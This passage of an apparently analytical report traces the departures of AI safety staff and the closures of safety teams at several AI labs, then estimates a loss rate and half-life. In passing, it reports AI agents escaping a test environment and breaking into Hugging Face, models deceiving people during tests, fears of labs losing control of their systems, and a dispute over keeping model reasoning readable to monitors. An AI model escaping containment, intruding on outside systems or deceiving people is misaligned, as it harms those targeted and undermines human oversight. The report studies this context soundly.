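Lilian Weng, who led a separate, broader unit called Safety Systems, left in November 2024 and later also joined Thinking Machines Lab. Of the employees originally on the Safety and Security Committee, other than Altman, only the head of security and the chief scientist still had the same or similar roles by April 2025.

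### Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati resigned. It lasted about sixteen months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the closure in February 2026, after OpenAI moved all seven members to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, became the company's "chief futurist".

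Whether this was a safety team depends on the roster. Its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, which is close to the founding commitment but is not the same as making a model less dangerous. That job alone would put it only on the wide roster, but it had also inherited projects from AGI Readiness. Those projects therefore lost the team responsible for them twice in about sixteen months, without anyone having to announce that they had stopped.

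By August 2026 Achiam had left OpenAI too, so "all reassigned" accurately described the seven people for only about six months.

### Safety joins research, July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024. His work included aligning models with human intentions and testing them for dangerous capabilities. He left in July 2026, the same week OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single executive, Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety.

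According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organization report to a research leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change in a memo. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. It is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger or OpenAI used his departure as an opportunity to merge.

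Safety Systems kept its name, a head and its purpose after Heidecke left, so the exit is the loss of one person rather than a team. Chloé Bakalar, who led OpenAI's work on ethics, left at around the same time. Losing senior people in quick succession is fairly serious for a function of this size, but an outsider can't tell from these two departures alone how many junior staff stayed.

### Did OpenAI close Preparedness?

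In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI assigned the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and called this streamlining. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to the narrower subject of AI systems that improve themselves.

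On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that strong research leaders covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". OpenAI gave the same statement to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW updated its own article. In that update, TNW conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

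In both accounts, specialists in each subject do the work inside a larger organization, as TNW points out. The accounts differ only on whether specialists who report to the head of safety amount to a "Preparedness team".

Checking whether Preparedness still has a head, members and a purpose helps a little in deciding whether it closed. OpenAI's statement names no head of Preparedness, only Jain, who is in charge of safety as a whole, and the last known head has a different job. That suggests a closure. But someone who tested in June whether a model could help make a pathogen, and did the same work in August under a different manager, still counts as safety staff. A coder could therefore easily record a team closure with almost no departures. Where the specialists now work also matters. OpenAI describes a merger within safety, whereas TNW describes the people who took over the work as working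 inside the teams that ship products, which would be closer to a break-up.

OpenAI had also described the arrangement in nearly the same words in April 2025, when its spokesperson said several teams shared the preparedness work. If that was a closure, the team lasted about 16 months and OpenAI then revived it, at the latest when it hired Scandinaro. If only the events of July 2026 count, the team lasted about 32 months. If OpenAI is right, the team still exists. All three readings are defensible, and a rate based on a handful of teams will change considerably depending on which one the coder picks.

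OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it rated a model called Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest rating. None of its models had received that rating before. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

### Three dismissals, autumn 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. Its fuller account later that month, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives both sides.

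The background is a technical dispute over how much of their reasoning AI models should write down. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it to check what the model is doing. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI and three rival labs. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer and write down less.

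Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and then wrote a similar one with colleagues. He says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then shared a version without company secrets. Korbak, meanwhile, was working with METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had let in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs.

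On 1 September the news site The Information published claims that a new technique in Astra made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings held at the same hour.

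OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

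The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and say that nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak says in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, even though his job was to talk to METR. Wang says she heard a different reason: that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year before, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman then said that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is quite unclear what Wang did wrong. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

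Balesni first wrote that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Later he said that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. A company worried about its most valuable trade secret would probably investigate disappearing messages whoever had sent them, but the messages would also be a good pretext for firing three employees it found awkward.

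The three researchers' tenure is easier to use. Balesni and Korbak joined in 2025 at the earliest, so we can learn little from their dismissal about the loss of OpenAI's founding generation. But it suggests that OpenAI was still hiring people with strong views on safety a year after Superalignment closed. The researchers worried most about those who remain. In an open letter on 8 October, they wrote that the way OpenAI had fired them was making former colleagues afraid to speak. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees, among others.

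### David Robinson's resignation, October 2026

David Robinson resigned days after the firings became public. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, and he explained his resignation in an Atlantic article titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a product, looks for problems and improves its guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Business Today reports that he wants safeguards of the kind used in nuclear power and aviation, and doubts that specific rules or new laws will be enough. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.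 It is not clear who took over the reports. TechCrunch's coverage of the resignation reported no link to the three dismissals.

OpenAI was defending iterative deployment years before Robinson arrived, so he may be describing a founding habit that has become dangerous rather than a decay in the company's character. He also mentions that after three and a half years he was among the longest-serving people at OpenAI. In a company that has grown this fast, most of the safety staff would probably be new as well.

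### People who came back, and people from outside

Madry, the first head of Preparedness, left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on AI in the economy. On 19 October he announced that he was returning because AI progress had entered "a different regime" in which safety had to become a central priority. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked Madry back to work on the pace and consequences of AI progress. Madry is hard to count because he stopped being safety staff in July 2024, left the company almost two years later, and is now arguably safety staff again. The simplest approach is probably to keep the 2024 loss and record a new arrival in 2026, since otherwise a team's past losses would change whenever somebody returned.

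In September 2026, five years after he stopped leading alignment research at OpenAI, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He is not an employee, so he would not appear on a roster of safety staff, but he may well have more say over a risky launch than he had in his old job.

On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the agreements came in the same week as a lawsuit in which California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of having a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

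The agreements are narrow. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the critic thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that Altman promised employee-like access in September, and that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Korbak, Balesni and Wang called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. The count does not treat these assessors as safety staff or as replacements for any who left.

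### How long each team lasted

The table includes units that still exist, and two committees that do not qualify as teams because their members mainly do other work. It surely misses some units that reporters never covered, and those are more likely to still be running. The size column is nearly empty, and without sizes a team of seven counts the same as a team of forty.

| Unit | Start | End | Size | What happened to its members | In dispute? |
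|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Unclear | Both leaders left; the work moved into research teams | No |
| AGI Readiness | Unclear | October 2024 | Unclear | Leader left; economists went to the chief economist, the rest to other teams | No |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | 7 | All reassigned; the leader had left OpenAI by August 2026 | Only whether it was a safety team |
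| Preparedness | Late 2023 | July 2026, or still exists | Unclear | Specialists now report to the head of safety; its last head changed jobs | Yes |
| Safety Systems | By 2024 | Still exists | Unclear | Third head since 2024; under a joint research and safety executive since July 2026 | No |
| Safety and Security Committee | May 2024 | Still exists | Varies | Most of the original staff members had left or changed roles by April 2025 | No |
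| Safety Advisory Group | By early 2025 | Still exists | Unclear | Staff committee whose leadership rotates yearly | No |

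## Record the departures and closures at other labs

OpenAI may be an unusual company, and Anthropic is the best lab to check for comparison. Its founders built it around safety, so it should be the lab most likely to keep the people it hired for safety work. Several employees left Anthropic in 2026 and publicly explained why. But as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic has never closed a named safety team, so its record consists almost entirely of individual departures.

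### Mrinank Sharma, February 2026

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025 until 9 February 2026. Landymore writes in *Doom and Gloom* that Sharma arrived in 2023, but Sharma wrote that he had reached San Francisco "two years ago" after finishing his PhD, which suggests early 2024. He therefore stayed for roughly two to three years.

His work covered both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. He studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He also developed defences against the use of AI to make biological weapons, helped put them into Anthropic's products, and wrote one of the first AI safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use). In his last project, he studied how AI assistants might distort people's humanity.

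In *Why I Left Anthropic*, written under the name mrinank, Sharma reprinted his farewell letter to colleagues. He praised their kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions, then said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no examples. In a footnote, he said he had covered the subject in two internal documents that confidentiality agreements stopped him from sharing. One was about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability.

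Reporters found the letter exasperating. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* raised the possibility that his shares had just vested. But Sharma had a legal reason to be vague, so the missing details don't mean he had nothing specific to complain about. The letter is still hard to use as evidence of imprint decay, because he never claimed that the pressures had grown. He was also especially proud of his recent work on internal transparency, so the company had at least let him try to fix the problem.

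Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* appeared, and it is unclear who took over the team. Sharma's resignation counts as a loss of safety staff but not as imprint transfer, because he planned to write, coach and perhaps take a poetry degree.

Anthropic also lost two other people besides Sharma. John Schulman left in early 2025, six months after joining from OpenAI. Dylan Scandinaro, who worked on catastrophic risk, left shortly before Sharma, and OpenAI hired him to run Preparedness. If people carry founding commitments with them, Scandinaro took Anthropic's to OpenAI, the company its founders had left.

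### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Coxon's resignation announcement was by far the most widely read in this record. He posted it on X on 8 September 2026, and a day later it had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns its basic abilities from very large amounts of data.

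Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes a complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". The researcher thought people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

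He also thought that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement on pace among American labs more feasible, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translated the thread into Turkish. He asked researchers at the labs to use the moment to demand different conditions.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building its models with strong safeguards. That statement doesn't address Coxon's main claim, which was about racing, not secrecy.

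Whether Jacob Coxon counts as safety staff depends on the date of the roster. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he joined Anthropic earlier in 2026, drawn by its reputation for safety, and worked on pretraining until a week before he resigned, when he moved to research on making models safer. A roster dated 31 August would leave him out, and one dated 7 September would include him. It is sensible to leave him out, because a single week of service would distort the average length of stay.

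His testimony is also better evidence about Anthropic's priorities in 2026 than about how they had changed. He had worked there for at most about eight months, too short a time to see a founding commitment fade. But he had little financial reason to flatter or exaggerate. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

### Joe Benton and the colleagues who stayed

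Joe Benton's departure got far less attention but is a much clearer loss. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doesn't mention how long he had been at the company.

He argued that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety. Anthropic's models had deceived people on the internet during tests, and he thought it was partly luck that the company hadn't had an incident as serious as OpenAI's. He worried most that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wanted labs to report safety incidents and near-misses, publish more about how fast their models were improving, and submit to independent assessment. His move, like Paul Christiano's exit from OpenAI, is an imprint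 transfer only in a loose sense.

Benton had planned to explain himself "at some point" and did so that week because of Coxon. Without the publicity around Coxon, he might have appeared in the record as one line on a professional profile, or not at all. Alberto also notes in *The Singularity Paradox* that journalists like to report moves from one lab to another and pay less attention to people who leave the industry. Any list based on news stories will therefore miss some of the people whose reasons matter most.

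It will also miss people who agree with the leavers but stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had been Benton's manager, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulated AI more strictly or the labs slowed down together. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

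Coxon and Hubinger described the danger in almost the same terms, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, so a resignation is not a reliable gauge of alarm. ContentGrip reports that Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best. The two seem to have differed on whether working inside the company still helped, and that belief is more relevant to imprint decay than their estimates of extinction risk. A resignation letter that is mostly about how dangerous AI is is therefore weak evidence that the lab has changed.

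### Shaya Zarkesh's letter, November 2026

Zarkesh claims that Anthropic has changed. He joined in October 2024 to work on reinforcement learning for models that operate a computer, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left around the end of August 2026, after about 22 months. He published his reasons in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on 26 November and updated them on 1 December. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

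He sets out a sequence. At first Anthropic was unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all. Then its strategy was to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. He adds that safety policies gave way to competition as well. One example is the company's promise to pause development on its own under certain conditions, which it dropped. Another is its reversal of a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it doesn't store a business customer's data. (Keeping the data would presumably have helped it to spot misuse.)

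Zarkesh believes that the founders were sincere, and that the trouble comes from what they believed. If they think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead is a moral duty, and almost any compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easy to defend. The company also has a reason to think badly of its competitors, because its own acceleration would be harder to justify if OpenAI were reasonably trustworthy. Zarkesh thinks employees feel the same pull personally. People who have built their identity around doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and he says he saw his own motivated reasoning clearly only after leaving.

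On this account, Anthropic's founding commitment stayed largely intact but led somewhere its founders may not have expected. David Robinson made a similar criticism of OpenAI. A half-life makes sense for a commitment that weakens over time, but it poorly describes a belief that stays strong while its consequences get worse. The promise to pause is different because Anthropic withdrew it, whatever the motive.

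Zarkesh's evidence has limits. He arrived more than three years after the founding, so he can't have seen the early part of the sequence. He also formed some of his views after leaving, in what he describes as hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He gives Anthropic considerable credit for recent sacrifices, including letting in outside evaluators and delaying its next large training run.

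He wasn't safety staff either, so neither of Anthropic's two most pointed critics belongs on the roster. This is a weakness in the counting rules, because Coxon and Zarkesh both joined partly for the company's commitment to safety. In a lab that recruits people for their values, engineers may hold the founding commitment as much as safety researchers do. A coder should keep a second list, separate from the roster, of people in other jobs who said they left over safety. The list can't produce a loss rate, because nobody knows how many engineers share those values, but it would record these cases.

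### People moving the other way at Anthropic

Over the same months, Anthropic was moving its own employees into safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

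Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, so 100 people is roughly 2% of the company. The four named safety losses over two years are Schulman, Scandinaro, Sharma and Benton. The real number is surely higher, but it would have to be far higher to outweigh the transfers.

These transfers don't change the loss among the original safety staff, but if they last, they do affect the share of resources that goes to safety. Someone who moves from reinforcement learning to alignment for six weeks while a training run is on hold hasn't really changed jobs, so a coder should check the same names again in the summer of 2027. Security is also one of the doubtful categories, so many of the new arrivals may appear only on the wide roster.

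### Google's Ethical AI group, 2020–21

The older cases come from large companies that set up teams to work on present-day harms such as bias. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research group. In late 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental harm. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

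Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after she searched her work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential files out of the company, while her supporters saw the firing as retaliation. OpenAI also cited rules on information when it fired three researchers in 2026, and their supporters also saw retaliation.

Google kept the Ethical AI group and made it one of several teams in a new responsible AI organization led by Marian Croak, a senior engineering executive. Samy Bengio, the research manager who had supervised Gebru, resigned in April 2021. In May, Croak said that Google planned to double its staff working on AI ethics to 200. Gebru founded an independent institute at the end of that year, and two more members of the group, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, left Google to join it in early 2022.

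Under the counting rules, the team survived, but its founding leaders count as departures. The planned growth shows why the two need separate entries, since a company can hire a hundred people to study bias after firing the two who built the group. Headcount also doesn't measure whether the new staff would feel free to publish a paper that embarrassed the company.

### Microsoft and Meta, 2022–23

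Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into features. The team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 moved most of the people then on it to other teams and left about seven. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated the team a few months after the reorganization, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

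The Office of Responsible AI remained and still set the company's rules. Former members of the closed team told Platformer that their job had been to apply those rules to products, so the office replaced them only in part. Microsoft responded that it had been increasing the number of people working on responsible AI across the company. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, said nearly 350 people did this work, 129 of them full time. Most of the 350 would not be on the roster, which includes only people whose main job is safety.

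The correct record of this two-step closure has one large loss by transfer in October 2022 and a small one by dismissal in March 2023. A coder who dates the closure to March 2023 and counts the people laid off will record a loss of only seven. That count misses the October transfers, which took most of the team and went unnoticed by outsiders at the time.

Meta broke up two teams. In September 2022 it disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group of about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019. Most members went to the generative AI product group, and others to a unit that builds AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that they would continue to support that work.

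Earlier layoffs and a reorganization had already shrunk Responsible AI, and Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy even before then. Judged by whether it still had a head, members and a purpose, the team closed in 2023 after about four years. It is much less certain that its members stopped doing safety work, and Meta's statement is consistent with either outcome. A bias specialist who joins a product group may have more influence on the product than before, or may spend her time on whatever the group is releasing next.

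### Google DeepMind

DeepMind is a better comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic than the rest of Google. Its founders were worried about the dangers of advanced AI when they started the company in 2010, and reportedly asked for an ethics board as a condition of selling it to Google in 2014. The sale and the 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab, were upheavals that could each have laid a new imprint over the original one.

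Its safety staff seem to have grown after the merger. In early 2024 it combined several groups into an organization for AI safety and alignment, responsible for present-day harms as well as risks from future systems. That August, the leaders of its AGI safety team wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. By those figures, the team nearly doubled in under two years (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9).

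The growth rates came without a list of members, so we can't tell from them how many of the original staff remained. DeepMind has lost senior people. Jan Leike worked there before OpenAI and Anthropic, so he counts as a loss for DeepMind and OpenAI, and possibly as a transfer to OpenAI and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had led work on supervising advanced AI, left for the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Neither quarrelled publicly with DeepMind when he left.

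Still, DeepMind's AGI safety team was growing fast in the same months that OpenAI's was shrinking, so the state of the industry alone doesn't explain why people left OpenAI in 2024. It is less clear what has happened at DeepMind since, because the published growth figures stop there.

### xAI

xAI, which Elon Musk launched in 2023, has left the thinnest record. It named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, but an adviser isn't an employee. Hendrycks's centre has continued to warn about extinction in its newsletter, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, described how public attention to the risk surged after Coxon resigned.

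In July 2025 researchers at other labs, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who later backed Coxon, criticized xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without the usual report on safety testing. In January 2026 CNN reported that three people, including the head of product safety, had recently left xAI's already small safety team. None gave a reason. Around the same time, users were getting Grok to produce sexualized images of real people without their consent. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that the safety organization at xAI was dead. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job there.

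His answer could be right, since a separate team can be powerless and a company without one could in theory be careful. But it can't be checked by counting staff. Without a roster, three departures could be a tenth of xAI's safety staff or nearly all of it. xAI also never made a commitment as detailed as OpenAI's Charter, so it is hard to say what commitment it would be losing.

### People, teams or both

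The table uses the same rules for every company. "Lost people" means that identifiable safety staff resigned or lost their jobs.

| Company | Main risks covered | Lost people? | Lost a team? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both | Yes, many | Yes, three, with a fourth in dispute | Work spread among other teams |
| Anthropic | Both | Yes, at least four | None known | More than 100 staff moved to safety projects |
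| Google (Ethical AI) | Present-day harms | Yes, both leaders and others | No | New responsible AI organization with plans to double |
| Microsoft (ethics and society) | Present-day harms | Yes | Yes | Office of Responsible AI continued |
| Meta (Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI) | Present-day harms | Unclear | Yes, two | Most Responsible AI staff moved to product and infrastructure groups |
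| Google DeepMind | Both | Some senior staff | None known | AGI safety team nearly doubled, 2023–24 |
| xAI | Unclear | Yes, at least three | Unclear | Unclear |

Only OpenAI and Microsoft clearly lost both people and teams. Microsoft's team shrank before it disappeared, while OpenAI's leaders usually left at about the same time as their teams closed. Google lost the people but kept the team, and Meta did roughly the reverse. A study that counted only team closures would rank Google above Meta on commitment to safety, while one that counted only resignations in the news would probably rank Meta higher.

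Anthropic's position in the table depends heavily on how much its former staff write about leaving. Sharma, Benton, Coxon and Zarkesh published more about their reasons than everyone who has left xAI's safety team combined, which makes Anthropic look more troubled than a lab whose staff leave without explaining why. A fair comparison would need a roster for each lab on the same date. Author lists could probably supply one for Anthropic and DeepMind, which publish a lot of safety research. They would be much less useful for xAI, and for Meta only a partial list of the people who moved into product groups seems possible.

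The cases at Google, Microsoft and Meta also can't show a founding commitment to safety fading, because those companies were between 14 and 44 years old when they set up the teams. They are more useful as examples of how long a responsibility team lasts at a company that adopted the idea late. Meta's Responsible AI team lasted about four years, compared with sixteen months for OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and ten months for its Superalignment team.

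## Convert the record into a loss rate

Calculating a loss rate requires a count of the people who stayed as well as those who left, and a usable count exists only for OpenAI. A former employee has counted its staff working on long-term risk, and the start and end dates of most of its safety teams are public.

### The formulas

Suppose that everyone in a group has the same chance of leaving in any given month, however long they have been there and whatever their colleagues do. The share still present after a time *t* is then

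S(t) = exp(−rt)

where *r* is the loss rate and exp is the exponential function. At a loss rate of 0.5 a year, 61% of the group remains after one year, 37% after two and 22% after three. The loss in the first year is 39% and not 50% because the rate applies to a group that is shrinking all the time.

Turned around, the formula gives the loss rate from two headcounts: r = −ln S(t) / t, where ln is the natural logarithm. The half-life follows from it:

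half-life = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.69 / r

At a loss rate r of 0.5 a year, the half-life is about 17 months. The average stay is 1/r, or 24 months, which is longer than the half-life because a few people stay for a very long time.

The formula gives a rate for any two headcounts, even if the losses didn't follow this curve. If all the departing staff left on the same day, the formula would still spread their departures smoothly over the whole period. Checking whether the rate was constant requires a series of counts, and nobody has published one for any lab.

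Dilution needs one more formula. If the workforce grows at a rate *g* while no safety staff join or leave, then

share(t) = share(0) × exp(−gt)

Kestrel, the invented lab that grew from 200 to 2,000 employees in five years while all twenty of its safety staff stayed, has a *g* of 0.46 a year, so safety's share of its workforce halves every 18 months. OpenAI grew much faster, from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024, a *g* of about 0.86 a year. At that rate, the share of a safety group of constant size halves in under ten months.

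When safety staff are also leaving, the two rates add, and the share falls as exp(−(r + g)t). To keep the share steady, a lab has to hire safety staff at a rate of r + g.

### Kokotajlo's count

The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left. Their work concerned catastrophic risks from future systems, but Goldman notes that it also produced some of the best methods for controlling present ones.

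Kokotajlo described a slow and steady exodus during 2024, and the article appeared on 26 August, so the losses took about eight months. The loss rate is −ln(16/30) divided by two-thirds of a year, or about 0.94 a year, which gives a half-life of about 9 months. At that rate, a lab would lose 61% of a group in a year.

The eight-month period is open to question. Kokotajlo picked 2024 because people were leaving then, and a period chosen for its departures will always give a high rate. If the same 30 people were already there in August 2023 and nobody left in the next four months, the losses took 12 months. The rate then falls to 0.63 a year and the half-life rises to about 13 months. Starting at the first departure that reporters noticed would be worse. Sherwood News dates the exit of William Saunders, a Superalignment team member, to February 2024, and starting there would exclude the earlier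 time when nobody left.

Both headcounts are also approximate. If "about 30" was 28 and "about 16" was 17, the half-life is 11 months, not eight. If they were 32 and 15, it is 7 months.

Kokotajlo was well informed but not neutral. He had done this kind of work himself and still had friends doing it at OpenAI, though he had left four months before he gave the count. He had also called the race to AGI reckless and said he wished he had quit sooner. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI praised its safety record but did not dispute Kokotajlo's figures or offer others.

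Later coverage adds less support than it seems to, because all of it repeats one man's estimate. His figures, 14 departures out of 30, come to 47%. Fortune (2024) wrote in October that around half of the safety-focused staff had left by August. The same month, Obsolete cited Fortune's August story for the claim that more than half had gone, so the fraction grew slightly as journalists repeated it.

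However, the number of leavers can be partly checked against published names. Goldman names eight besides Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, including John Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo and Saunders bring the total to twelve. Sherwood News adds Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher who left in April, and Fortune (2024) adds Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. That makes fourteen, which matches Kokotajlo's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since Kokotajlo didn't publish his list and may have left some of these people off it, but he can hardly have inflated the number by much.

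The figure of 30 is much harder to check, because nobody has named the 16 who stayed. Whether someone works on "AGI safety" is also partly a matter of opinion, and a disillusioned critic of the company might well count only people who shared his worries. With the same 14 leavers, a group of 40 would give a half-life of 13 months, and a group of 50 would give 17.

Internal moves could instead shorten the estimated half-life. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Those people still count as safety staff. But if three of the 16 had in practice moved to product work, only 13 safety staff remained, and the half-life drops below 7 months.

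### Chance and shared causes

In a group of only 30 people, the number who leave in any eight months depends partly on luck. If each person had the same underlying chance of leaving and decided independently, a loss of 14 would be compatible with an underlying chance of about 30% to 64% (the 95% confidence interval, by a standard method for small samples). The half-life could then be anywhere from 5 to 15 months with an eight-month window, or from 8 to 23 months with a 12-month window.

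But these people almost certainly didn't decide independently. They lived through the same board crisis in November 2023, when three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and Kokotajlo said that this "sort of sealed the deal" for him. In May 2024, many of them lost the same two leaders and, in the same week, the same team. Even if, as Kokotajlo also said, nobody coordinated the departures and people were "individually giving up", they could have been responding to the same events.

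Statisticians correct for this by dividing the group's size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each cluster and ρ measures how closely its members' decisions are tied, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (they all go or all stay). Suppose the 30 people worked in clusters of five with a ρ of 0.5. These values are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but they seem plausible for close colleagues. The divisor is then 3, so the 30 people provide as much information as ten independent ones. The interval for the share lost widens to between 21% and 74%, and the half-life, estimated at eight months, could be from 4 to 23 months.

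So the count is evidence that OpenAI was losing these staff quickly in 2024, with a half-life probably below two years, but it doesn't justify a figure as precise as nine months.

### What the rate implies for August 2026

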